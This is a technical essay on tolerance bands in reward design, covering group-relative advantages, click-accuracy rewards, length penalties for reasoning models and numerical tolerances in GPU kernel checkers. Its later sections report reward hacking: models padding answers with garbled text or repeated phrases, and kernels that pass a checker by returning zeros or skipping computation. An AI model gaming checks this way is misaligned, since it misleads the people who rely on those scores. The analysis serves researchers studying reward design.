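A designer can start by measuring how much the recorded outcome varies when nothing important has changed. If measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the measurement of a perfect outcome falls within a band of half-width σ only 68% of the time, and within one of half-width 2σ 95% of the time. A hard band much narrower than 2σ therefore mostly rewards luck. Simulator errors also limit how narrow a useful band can be. TCV's boundary error was 0.7 cm or more on the real machine whichever reward the policy had trained with, so a difference of 0.2 cm in simulation meant little.

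The designer should next establish how large an error the application can tolerate. If that error is well above the noise and all smaller errors are equally acceptable, a flat band of that width is reasonable, with some allowance for the system settling at the band's edge. If smaller errors are still better, the score should slope all the way to the target, which means setting `good` to 0 so that the width depends only on `bad`. If the application needs more precision than the sensors can measure, the designer should improve the sensors before narrowing the reward.

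Whether to use one stage or two depends on where the policy starts. The designer can calculate the score's slope at typical starting errors and compare it with any secondary penalty. If the policy starts close to the goal, as in the simpler TCV task, a tight reward from the start is simplest and may work best. If the policy must first discover a new configuration, a wide reward followed by one tighter stage has better support than tightening throughout training.

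It is time to tighten the band when the policy completes the whole task reliably and its error has stopped falling. Error should be measured in physical units because the same error gets a lower score under a tighter reward, so scores aren't comparable across widths. Before switching, the designer can score the policy's current outcomes with the new reward. If nearly all score close to zero, the step is too large or the exploration noise has become too small. If stored experience includes the outcomes, rescoring it with the new reward also removes one source of conflicting signals.

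Finally, a copy of the policy should keep training on the old reward for the same amount of training, and both versions should be tested in rougher conditions than they trained in. In the snowflake task, extra training alone produced about a third of the improvement over the baseline, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the tighter reward.

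## Rewarding approximate answers from language models

A language model sometimes has to answer with a number or a point on a screen, and an automatic checker can accept any answer close enough to the right one. The reward then has a tolerance band, like the rewards for plasma controllers. But the usual method of training language models compares several answers to the same prompt and uses only the differences between their rewards, so a good answer gets no credit if the others are equally good, and a negligible difference can count as much as a large one.

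### Scoring answers against each other

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. It then turns each score Rᵢ into a group-relative advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + a tiny constant),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the scores in that group, and the constant prevents division by zero. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

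Fang and colleagues trained their transit-delay models this way, with eight answers per prompt. They compared the three rewards described earlier: a hard band, plain error, and partial credit, which is max(0, 1 − (e/δ)^α) for an error e.

Suppose a disruption lasted 20 minutes and a group contains four predictions. With δ = 5 and α = 1, the advantages are:

| Prediction | Error | Hard band | Partial credit | Plain error |
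|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 20 | −1.73 | −1.18 | −1.71 |

The hard band encourages the first three predictions equally. Partial credit discourages 24, even though it is inside the band, because the group contains better answers. Plain error also ranks the predictions, but one very large error can make the other predictions' advantages nearly equal. If the last prediction were 400 instead of 40, the other three advantages would be 0.59, 0.58 and 0.57, almost the same as under the hard band.

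In a group of eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage between −2.65 and 2.65, however large the errors are. This weakens the argument that unbounded errors make training erratic. A wild guess can't make the update arbitrarily large, but it can make the advantages of the good answers nearly identical.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If every answer in a group lands inside a hard band, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every answer misses. When each answer independently has a chance p of landing in the band, the share of groups of eight that give no signal is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

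| Chance of landing in the band | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

The real share is usually higher than this formula gives when applied to the average chance, because some prompts are much easier than others. With one prompt that Fang and colleagues tried, the models started with only 6–9% of predictions within five minutes of the truth. If the chance were 7.5% on every prompt, 54% of groups would contain no prediction inside a five-minute band.

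Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, measured the problem in models that learn where to click on a screenshot. Each training step used two screenshots, and in 38.2% of steps during the first pass through the data, every sampled click missed on at least one of them. The model would therefore have learned nothing from between 19.1% and 38.2% of the screenshots.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out groups whose answers all earn the same reward, so that they don't dilute the useful ones. In the version that Fang and colleagues describe, a group is kept only if at least one answer is inside the tolerance and at least one is outside. That rule suits a hard band better than partial credit. When δ = 5, a group with errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes earns partial credit of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This ranking is useful for training, but the rule discards the group because all four predictions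 are inside the band. Partial credit therefore can't train the model to reduce its errors further in the groups where it is already doing well.

Lian and colleagues make hard prompts easier instead of dropping them. When every click misses, they crop the screenshot to a smaller area that still contains the target and let the model try again, up to four attempts in total. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, by 12.4%. They choose the crop at random from several that contain the target. If the target were always in the centre of the crop, the model could learn to earn the reward by clicking the middle of the image without reading the instruction.

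A group whose answers all get the same reward is the extreme case of low reward variance. If training subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the push towards better answers would weaken as the scores got closer together. For a hard band, the strength of that push is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that pass. This product is 0.25 when half the answers pass and 0.0099 when 1% do. Even if a reward ranked every prediction correctly, training would be a thousand times slower with scores spread over a range of 0.001 than with scores spread over a range of 1.

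### How a tiny difference becomes the whole signal

Dividing by the standard deviation restores the strength of the signal, but it does so even for differences that don't matter. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and scores of 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 have almost exactly the same advantages. Adding 0.000001 to the denominator shrinks the advantages of the closely spaced scores by less than 0.1%, and adding 0.0001 shrinks them by about 8%.

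Suppose a hard band gives 1 point and a secondary term, such as a bonus for short answers, gives up to 0.003. In a group with both hits and misses, the bonus hardly changes the advantages. Once every answer is inside the band, only the bonus differs between answers, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those small differences up to full-size advantages. Making the bonus ten times smaller doesn't help unless it becomes comparable to the small constant added to the standard deviation.

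In the running example with noise of s = 0.1, the best policy aims at 0.73 and misses the band 0.33% of the time. If training uses group-relative advantages in groups of eight, a group with no misses pushes the policy outwards, because the movement penalty alone sets the advantages. In a group with one miss, the miss has an advantage of about −2.65 and the others about 0.38, which pushes the policy inwards.

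These pushes balance when the policy aims at about 0.86, where 9% of outcomes miss. This policy's expected score is 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the best policy. Making the penalty 100 times smaller barely moves this balance point, because the division cancels the reduction. So group-relative training can bring a policy closer to the edge than is best for its expected score.

DAPO's rule prevents this if it counts hits and misses, as in the version above, because it then drops the groups that push outwards. A rule that checked only whether total scores differed would keep them. Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps a small term small but brings back slow learning when rewards vary little.

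The same amplification helps when the designer cares about the small difference. With α = 1, widening a partial-credit band from 10 to 30 minutes cuts the score gap between any two predictions inside both bands to a third. If every prediction in the group is inside both bands, the division cancels this change and the advantages stay the same.

### What happened with the transit delays

The best model that Fang and colleagues trained put 47.1% of its predictions within five minutes of the recorded duration. The best conventional method, support vector regression on features of the alert text, reached 34.9%, so the relative gain was 35%. The 47.1% is probably somewhat high because it came from the best of many runs, but the weaker runs in the same comparison also beat 34.9%.

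The conventional method had a lower average error, 30.9 minutes compared with 39.9. The language models did even worse on extreme errors, and all four in the main comparison had a larger mean squared error than a predictor that always gives the average duration. Partial credit is flat outside the band, so when a disruption lasts 1,000 minutes, a model earns no more for predicting 500 than for predicting 50.

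Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though. In a matched comparison, the model trained on plain error, which has no flat region, had an average error of 39.4 minutes, compared with 38.5 for partial credit. Group-relative advantages may be responsible. They divide each group's scores by that group's standard deviation, so an error of 600 minutes on one alert can count no more than an error of 6 minutes on another. Support vector regression adds up the errors on their original scale, which gives large errors on long disruptions more weight in training.

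Fang and colleagues also varied the width δ and the exponent α of the partial-credit reward, using the same 8-billion-parameter model for all of these runs. The third column gives the difference in reward between a 1-minute error and a 4-minute error.

| α | δ (minutes) | Difference in reward | Within 5 minutes | Average error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.15 | 47.1% | 39.9 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.017 | 41.8% | 38.7 |
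| 1 | 10 | 0.30 | 45.4% | 38.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.10 | 41.6% | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.32 | 43.6% | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.13 | 43.4% | 36.2 |

Widening the band reduced five-minute accuracy most at the value of α for which it also shrank the difference in reward most. With α = 2, the difference shrank by a factor of nine and accuracy fell by 11%. With α = 0.5, the difference shrank by a factor of about 2.5 and accuracy barely changed. This makes sense if many groups contain a prediction far outside the band, because that prediction dominates the standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation then can't restore the small differences among the others. The difference in reward doesn't fully explain accuracy, since at δ = 10, α = 0.5 had the largest difference of the three values of α and the lowest accuracy.

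The hard band did worst in the comparison reported in the introduction to tolerance bands, but that comparison was a little unfair. The band extended 30 minutes on each side, so predictions within five minutes earned no extra reward. The hard band's result by its own standard is more telling, with about 77% of predictions within 30 minutes, compared with 81% under partial credit.

Several hard-band runs lost accuracy near the end of training, and the hard band was the only reward with runs that finished below the conventional methods. Fang and colleagues blame the coarseness of the reward. Errors in the recorded durations may be a more specific cause. As the model improves and more groups become uniform, the groups that still contain both hits and misses increasingly have predictions near the edge of the band, where such an error can decide which predictions pass. The study doesn't test this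 explanation.

Small differences between these runs deserve little weight. The results include two different figures for the effect of replacing DAPO with GRPO from the same starting configuration, a fall of 2.4% and a rise of 0.2%. They also include two figures for a change of base model, a fall of 4.9% and a fall of 0.9%. Plain error's 2.9% deficit is within that range. The hard band's deficit of 10.6% is well outside it, and was 13.2% under GRPO.

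### Guessing common durations

A model that can't tell from an alert how long a disruption will last can still choose its guess to suit the band. Under a hard band, the best guess is the centre of the window of width 2δ that contains the most probability. Most passenger incidents and train faults in the New York data last between 5 and 15 minutes, so guessing 10 minutes with a five-minute band would earn the reward for many of them.

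Fang and colleagues don't report how the predictions were distributed, so it is unclear whether they bunched at common values. Such guessing would produce high five-minute accuracy and a large squared error, but so would a model that read the alerts well and underestimated the rare long disruptions.

Models may rely on typical values when prompts include them. In one comparison, some prompts listed only the categories of disruption, and others added statistics for each category, including its average and median duration. Adding the statistics lowered the average error by 11% but also lowered five-minute accuracy by 8.9%, as if predictions had moved towards the category averages.

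The predictor that always gives the average duration is a weak check for this kind of guessing. Durations are skewed, with an average of 42.6 minutes and a median of 13, so few disruptions last close to the average. A better check would be a predictor that gives the most common duration for each category. If a trained model barely beat that, its accuracy would be weak evidence of how well it read the alert.

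### Clicking on a target

Models that operate computers have to turn an instruction such as "open the settings" into a point on the screen. The usual reward is 1 for a click anywhere inside the target's box and 0 for a click outside it, so the edge of a button scores the same as its centre. Lian and colleagues argue that this leads the model to learn where an element's boundaries are instead of where its centre is. Their reward for a click inside the box is

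1 + exp(−Cd²),

where d is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, and C sets how quickly the bonus falls. A click outside still scores 0.

Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Spotlight*, tested a similar reward, which is 1 plus a bonus that grows towards the centre inside the target and again 0 outside it. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, used a reward that follows a Gaussian curve centred on the target, with no cut-off at the edge. The curve's standard deviation is half the target's width or height. A second term measures how well the model's predicted box overlaps the true one.

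| Reward | Centre | Middle of one edge | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-or-miss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lian and colleagues | 2 | 1 + exp(−C) | 0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 1 + bonus | 1 | 0 |
| Tang and colleagues, Gaussian term | 1 | 0.61 | Falls smoothly towards 0 |

The claim that a hit-or-miss reward teaches a policy to aim for boundaries seems too strong. A policy settles at the edge of a tolerance band when it gains something by being there, and clicking near the edge of a button has no obvious advantage. Clicks would probably stay scattered inside the button, because the training signal that moves them towards the centre weakens once most of them hit.

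Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, divided the inside of each box into zones and gave a larger bonus for zones nearer the centre. After training with this reward, the model's clicks clustered much more tightly around the centre than after training with a hit-or-miss reward. The plot shows distances on the screen without adjusting for element size, so readers can't tell from it whether any clicks gathered at the edges.

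### Why the click results differ

Tang and colleagues compared three training rewards by accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. The hit-or-miss reward led to 87.4% accuracy, a Gaussian reward that applied only inside the box led to 88.4%, and a Gaussian reward that applied everywhere led to 93.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding near misses, and little from rewarding the centre more than the edge.

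The one-point gain from the slope inside the box may not be real. The paper tests the same setting, a standard deviation of half the element's width, under two names and reports accuracies of 93.3% and 91.4%. Either one description is wrong or repeated runs differ by about two points.

Rewarding near misses gives a training signal even when every click in a group misses the target. Tang and colleagues followed ten hard examples that the model initially got wrong. The average distance to the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels with the Gaussian reward, but moved erratically between 200 and 400 pixels with hit-or-miss rewards.

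A Gaussian this narrow can help from surprisingly far away. For a button 100 pixels wide, the Gaussian term is only about 0.00000005 at a horizontal distance of 290 pixels and 0.000004 at 250. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain this, because it can turn even these differences into a full-sized signal if the constant in the denominator is small enough or absent. The overlap term may also help because it falls off more slowly. With a predicted box of the right size, it is 0.015 at 290 pixels and 0.044 at 250, so the two terms work like the wide and narrow Gaussians in the drone reward. The Gaussian term alone still reached 92.1%, so the overlap term wasn't essential.

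The width also had to match the target. With the same standard deviation for every element, accuracy fell to 87.8%, hardly better than hit-or-miss.

The other studies gave no reward outside the box, and their results vary. The figures below for Wu and colleagues are averages of the clicking accuracy they report on four sets of computer tasks. Model size is in billions of parameters.

| Study | Model size | Hit-or-miss reward | Higher reward near the centre, none outside |
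|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | 3 | baseline | 10% higher |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Lei and colleagues | 7 | baseline | marginally lower |

Smaller models gained more, plausibly because their clicks scatter more widely, so aiming closer to the centre turns more near misses into hits. The benchmarks also have a hard band, since they count a click anywhere in the box as correct. A model whose clicks already land well inside the box could therefore become more precise without its score changing.

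A centre bonus could also add less in Lei and colleagues' setup. Their model zooms in on parts of the screen before it clicks, and the final click accounts for only 30% of the reward. The rest depends on how well it zooms and whether it uses its tools correctly. These other scores usually differ within a group even if every final click hits, so the centre bonus is one small difference among several. The model had also already learned from 2,561 worked examples. Any of these factors might explain the result, and so might chance, since a marginal difference between single runs is weak evidence.

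Wu and colleagues also compared their zones with a continuous reward modelled on that of Tang and colleagues. For the smaller model, average clicking accuracy was 80.1% with the continuous reward and 81.4% with zones. They argue that a continuous reward reflects small differences that have little to do with quality, and that zones suppress them. Group-relative advantages would amplify these differences, because a group of eight nearly identical clicks still produces full-sized advantages under a continuous reward. With zones, the clicks earn the same reward and the advantages are zero. The number of zones made some difference, with success rates across all the planning tasks averaging 66.9% with two zones, 70.5% with four and 69.6% with eight.

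These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards outside the box matter most, because the zones gave no such rewards and still worked slightly better. The studies used different tasks and training data, so they don't directly contradict each other. Testing the zones with and without a slope outside the box would help settle the question.

### When the reward carries no information

Researchers call a reward spurious when it varies but carries no information about the quality of an answer. The simplest example is a coin flip for each answer. Unlike a group with identical scores, a group with random scores produces full-sized advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales differences the same way whether they come from luck or quality. Every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel over time and the model should drift randomly.

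They don't always cancel, because GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. With a typical setting, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to at most 1, a ratio of 1.11, so the upper limit never applies to it. If random updates push its probability below 0.72, the lower limit blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. A token with a probability of 0.01 meets a limit on both sides, at 0.008 and 0.012. On average, a random reward can therefore favour tokens that already have a high probability. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further but changes nothing for the token at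 0.9.

This effect requires several updates from the same batch, because the ratio is 1 at the first update. Fang and colleagues made only one update per batch, so it shouldn't have affected their results.

Where the effect occurs, it can raise a benchmark score even if the model learned nothing from the reward. If the model's most likely way of answering is also its best, strengthening it improves results. An improvement over the untrained model therefore does not by itself show that a tolerance band was informative. A fairer comparison is with a copy of the model trained for just as long on the same scores, shuffled randomly among the answers in each group.

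## Length limits for language model answers

Most rewards that limit the length of a language model's answers contain a tolerance band, because any answer under the limit earns the same length score. Models trained with such a reward have sometimes produced answers well below the limit and lost accuracy, even though nothing in the reward favours very short answers.

### Why training limits length

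Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning tends to make these steps longer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model with a maximum answer length of either 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The higher maximum nearly doubled the average length but raised the reward only slightly. Answers also grew longer on simple questions that the model already got right.

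They call this "length inertia" and attribute it to a loss that sums the training signal over every token, which gives a long correct answer more influence than a short one. When they divided each answer's signal by its length, answers stopped growing. But the explanation seems incomplete, since a long wrong answer also has more influence, in the opposite direction. And if every answer to an easy question is correct, the answers all have a group-relative advantage of zero, so the extra length on such questions must have carried over from training on harder ones.

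Longer answers take more computing power and aren't always better. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of various kinds and strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best penalised version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. But for another of the three models, the version without a penalty did about as well as any.

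Training also needs a hard maximum length, and the system cuts off any answer that reaches it. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, points out that treating these answers as failures adds noise, because some contain sound reasoning and are just too long.

### The main designs

An exact-target reward falls as an answer's length moves above or below the requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the requested length in the prompt and trained a model to answer correctly and match that length. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, tried this on a 32-billion-parameter model, with targets between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The model improved at mathematics and coding but didn't learn to keep to the requested length, although smaller models had learned much faster. The researchers say the runs were too short, and leave open whether a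 heavier length penalty would have helped.

Another design is flat up to a limit and then falls. *DAPO*'s version, the soft overlong punishment, adds this penalty to the score for correctness:

- 0 if ℓ ≤ Lmax − Lcache
- (Lmax − Lcache − ℓ) / Lcache if Lmax − Lcache < ℓ ≤ Lmax
- −1 if ℓ > Lmax

Here ℓ is the answer's length, Lmax is the maximum length, and Lcache is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. If Lmax is 1,000 tokens and Lcache is 200, answers of up to 800 tokens are not penalized, an answer of 900 tokens loses 0.5 points, and an answer of more than 1,000 tokens loses a full point.

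*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) uses a triangular reward, which peaks when the length ℓ equals a budget L. The reward rises as ℓ/L up to the budget, falls as 2 − ℓ/L until twice the budget, and stays at 0 after that. It works like an exact-target reward, except that the training schedule sets the target instead of a user. The paper compares it with a band reward, which is 1 for every length up to L and then falls in the same way.

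The band reward equals *DAPO*'s soft overlong penalty plus 1, with Lmax = 2L and Lcache = L. The added 1 doesn't change group-relative advantages, so the comparison also tests *DAPO*'s penalty at this setting.

### A flat band against a triangular reward

Hammoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a token budget that shrank in steps from 256 to 87. Their results for the triangular reward match those of their model trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so the model trained with the band reward presumably used the same problems.

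| Test problems | Tokens, triangular | Tokens, band | Accuracy, triangular | Accuracy, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89 | 70 | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 90 | 61 | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM+ (altered GSM8K problems) | 110 | 98 | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| College Math | 187 | 132 | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 201 | 112 | 37.4% | 30.8% |
| Average | 135 | 94 | 57.9% | 55.0% |

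The triangular reward produced higher accuracy on every test, but also answers over 40% longer on average. Length alone probably doesn't explain the accuracy gap. Another triangular run, with smaller and more frequent budget cuts, averaged 132 tokens on MATH500, not far above the 112 with the band reward, and still scored 38.4%.

The evidence comes from a single model with budgets of at most 256 tokens, and the results table has no error bars. With 500 test problems, the 6.6-point gap on MATH500 has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of problems alone, and variation between training runs would add to that. Other training changes also had large effects. For example, cutting the budget in equal steps instead of by a constant factor raised MATH500 accuracy from 37.4% to 42.8% at almost the same length. The direction of the result is believable, but a repeat could easily find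 a gap of a different size.

### Why the band led to shorter answers

On GSM8K and SVAMP, the band model's answers averaged 70 and 61 tokens, well below the 87-token budget. An answer of 60 tokens scores no higher for length than one of 80, so something other than the band reward must have shortened the answers. This contradicts Hammoud and colleagues' suggestion that giving full reward to very short answers encourages the model to write them.

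One possible explanation is a safety margin, like the one a noisy policy keeps from the edge of a tolerance band. Suppose answers to one question vary in length with a standard deviation of 15 tokens. If they average 87 tokens, half exceed the budget. If they average 70, only 13% do, but two thirds of groups of eight still contain an overlong answer. When every answer in such a group is correct, the overlong ones get negative advantages, even if they exceed the budget by only a few tokens. This pushes the average length down, and under the band reward only a loss of accuracy pushes it back up. Under the triangular reward, answers that are too short also lose points, which is consistent with the average of 89 tokens on GSM8K.

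The easy training problems probably explain more of the damage on MATH500. If school arithmetic often needs fewer than 87 tokens, the band model could learn to write very short solutions without losing much accuracy in training. It would then write them for competition problems that need more steps. The triangular reward gives a correct 50-token answer only 57% of the length score, so it discourages very short solutions even on problems where 50 tokens are enough.

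The shrinking budget seems a weaker explanation, because both models trained with it and it gave no incentive to shorten answers below 87 tokens. It could still have contributed, since repeated cuts may teach a model to shorten its answers in general, and only the triangular reward would correct answers that became too short. A band run with a fixed 87-token budget would help to test this, but Hammoud and colleagues don't report one. A plot of answer lengths during training would test the first explanation, and training the band model on harder problems would test the second.

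### How fast to shrink the budget

A shrinking budget did help the triangular reward. After training on GSM8K, the model scored 86.2% with a shrinking budget and 82.7% with the budget fixed at 87 tokens throughout, at nearly the same answer length. Hammoud and colleagues also varied the number of cuts between 256 and 87 tokens:

| Number of cuts | Budget after each cut, relative to before | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MATH500 |
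|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 248 | 52.4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 70% | 135 | 57.9% | 37.4% |
| 7 | 86% | 115 | 57.9% | 38.4% |

The flat region beyond twice the budget may explain why the single cut left answers so long. After that cut, every answer of more than 174 tokens gets a length score of 0. A model that usually writes 256 tokens gains nothing by writing 220, so the reward does little to encourage shorter answers. The model trained with the single cut averaged 178 tokens on GSM8K, about where the reward begins to rise. After a cut to 70%, by contrast, an answer at the old budget still earns 0.57, and a slightly shorter one earns more.

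A triangular budget should therefore never shrink by more than half in one step, and smaller cuts are safer. This doesn't explain the 9.8% on MATH500, which is so low that something else may have gone wrong in that run.

### A length collapse in a medical model

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used the soft overlong penalty on a 32-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The average answer fell from 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465 by the end of the run. They report that length swung widely after step 500 and dropped sharply after step 600. They considered the final average reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but some answers were poorly written and seemed to contain invented material.

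The paper compares two settings, with the maximum length at either two or four times the length at which the penalty begins. Both led to nearly the same answer length, though the second took longer to reach it. The paper doesn't give either limit in tokens, so it isn't clear how far below the threshold the answers fell.

Adly and colleagues conclude that the penalty was too blunt and suppressed necessary reasoning. But the average penalty had moved towards zero as answers shortened, so by then most answers were probably in the flat region. Other features of the training could have let answers keep shrinking. A model can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without much reasoning, so short answers may have lost little accuracy reward. The researchers had also removed the KL penalty, which would have kept the model closer to its original way of answering.

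The instability may also have had another cause. Adly and colleagues replaced the soft penalty with a reward that favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, and training became unstable again around step 526. Both times, the instability began soon after about step 469, when the model seems to have seen all of its training questions once.

With the replacement reward, the model started repeating phrases to make its answers longer, so Adly and colleagues had to add a penalty for repetition.

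### A bonus for reaching a minimum length

Some length rewards also have a lower limit. In *LenGuard-GPC*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about several pictures of the same scene. For each token, they compared the model's predictions with and without a one-sentence hint and penalised the difference. These penalties add up over the answer, so longer answers tend to lose more reward.

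A bonus for reaching a minimum length would counteract this, but Tao and colleagues warn that a flat bonus could make answers bunch at the minimum. This would be edge settling, because every token beyond the minimum adds to the penalty and earns nothing. They use a bonus that rises instead:

| Answer length in tokens | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Under 160 | 0 |
| 160 to 360 | Rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.30 |
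| 361 to 768 | 0.30 |
| Over 768 | 0 |

The bonus rises by 0.00025 per token, and the penalty is 0.005 times the KL divergence between the predictions. If the bonus counts in full, a longer answer scores higher only if the average divergence is below 0.05 per token. Above that, the best length is still 160 tokens, or shorter if the divergence is above about 0.31. The rising bonus therefore prevents bunching only when the hint hardly changes the model's predictions.

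Tao and colleagues didn't measure the bunching they warn about. They report no run with a flat bonus and no distribution of answer lengths. Removing the bonus altogether lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 36.1% to 33.5%, but this doesn't show that a rising bonus works better than a flat one. The full method averaged 261.9 tokens on that benchmark and 121.6 on another, which is below the minimum, but these averages can't show whether answers bunched at 160 tokens.

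### Text after the answer

The rule for where an answer ends can also create a flat region. Tang, Cao and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers in the right format. Their looser format required only a marked section of reasoning followed by an answer, and put no limits on what came next. During training, outputs grew rapidly longer while the reward stayed the same. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer.

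The stricter format also required marks around the answer, followed immediately by the token that ends the output. Answers with extra text then lost credit, and the runaway growth in length stopped. A length penalty would have penalized useful reasoning along with the garbled text, so it makes sense to check the format before tightening the length limit.

### Choosing a design

An exact target suits a product whose users choose how long the model should think, but the model loses points for answering an easy question briefly. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise that trains the model for about 300 steps on exact targets, then for about 100 steps with the requested length only as a maximum. The second stage aims to shorten answers where possible.

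If the only concern is overly long answers, the natural choice is a reward that stays flat up to the limit and then falls gradually. The designer should expect answers to settle below the limit, and should set it high enough to leave room for the hardest questions. The training problems should include some of those questions, so that overly short answers lose accuracy reward.

Separate limits for different kinds of question can also help. In the last stage of training, Tang, Cao and colleagues gave their trillion-parameter model three modes with different maximum lengths. On AIME 2026, the model scored 68.8% with a maximum of 4,000 tokens, 90.8% with 16,000 and 91.4% in the longest mode. Across all their tests, the middle mode used about 40% as many tokens as the longest.

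A triangular reward is worth trying if answers become too short under a flat one. The triangular reward gives credit for tokens whether or not they are useful, so the designer should check some of the longer answers for padding.

Rewards that always prefer the shorter of two answers need more care. In a test in *PACE* (2026), penalizing answers based on their length relative to other answers to the same question caused training accuracy to collapse after about 150 steps. Nohara and colleagues applied a similar penalty only to correct answers and don't report such a collapse.

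The steepness of the penalty also matters. *InftyThink+* (2026) rewards a model for using fewer rounds of reasoning. A quadratic reward, which penalises a moderate number of extra rounds only mildly, worked better than linear or logarithmic rewards. Those made the model stop too early.

Giving a length reward only to correct answers removes one easy way to exploit it, which is to give wrong answers of the right length. In one setting, Hammoud and colleagues weighted correctness at 0.3 and length at 0.6. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer of exactly 87 tokens earns 0.6, while a correct answer of 174 tokens earns 0.3. Swapping the weights raised accuracy on GSM8K from 85.4% to 87.3% and lengthened answers by only about one token. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also restricts its length adjustments to correct answers, but mainly to avoid rewarding parts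 of a failed line of reasoning.

The designer has to find the right limit by experiment, whatever the shape of the penalty, because Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between models and methods. The right limit can also depend on how people will use the model. In their tests, the most common answer across repeated attempts was correct more often as answers grew longer, even where single attempts stopped improving or got worse. A system that takes a majority vote may therefore need a higher limit than one that answers once.

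## Numerical tolerances in automatic code checkers

When a language model writes a numerical program, an automatic checker usually accepts any output close enough to that of a reference program. Most of the evidence on how models exploit this comes from GPU kernels, small programs that each run an operation such as matrix multiplication in parallel on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a model has to write faster kernels for 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Once a kernel's output is within the tolerance band, only its speed matters, and leaving out part of the calculation is a very effective way to make it faster.

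### Why correct kernels disagree

Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps affects the result. The standard 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU kernel splits a long sum into parts that run at the same time, so it usually adds the numbers in a different order from the reference implementation.

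*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rounding error in a sum of N numbers grows roughly with √N, reaching about 0.00012 for a million numbers in float32. Several such sums in a row can bring the error to about 0.0006. A checker that required identical outputs would reject almost every kernel that computes such sums.

The usual test compares each entry x of the output with the matching entry y of the reference. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives the version that PyTorch uses:

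|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. With both set to 0.01, the test allows an error of 0.06 when the reference is 5. The absolute tolerance is needed for references at or near zero. If the exact answer is 0 and rounding produces 0.00000001, a relative tolerance alone would allow no error and would fail a good kernel.

But when the reference is 0.001, the same test allows an error of 0.01001, ten times the correct value. Putting x = 0 into the formula shows that an output of zero passes whenever

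|y| ≤ atol / (1 − rtol),

which is about 0.0101 in this example. If every correct entry is smaller than that, a kernel can pass by returning nothing but zeros.

### KernelBench problems that zeros can pass

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) reports that this happens on 4 of the first 60 KernelBench problems. KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for float32 and to 0.01 for 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which Agarwal and colleagues used throughout.

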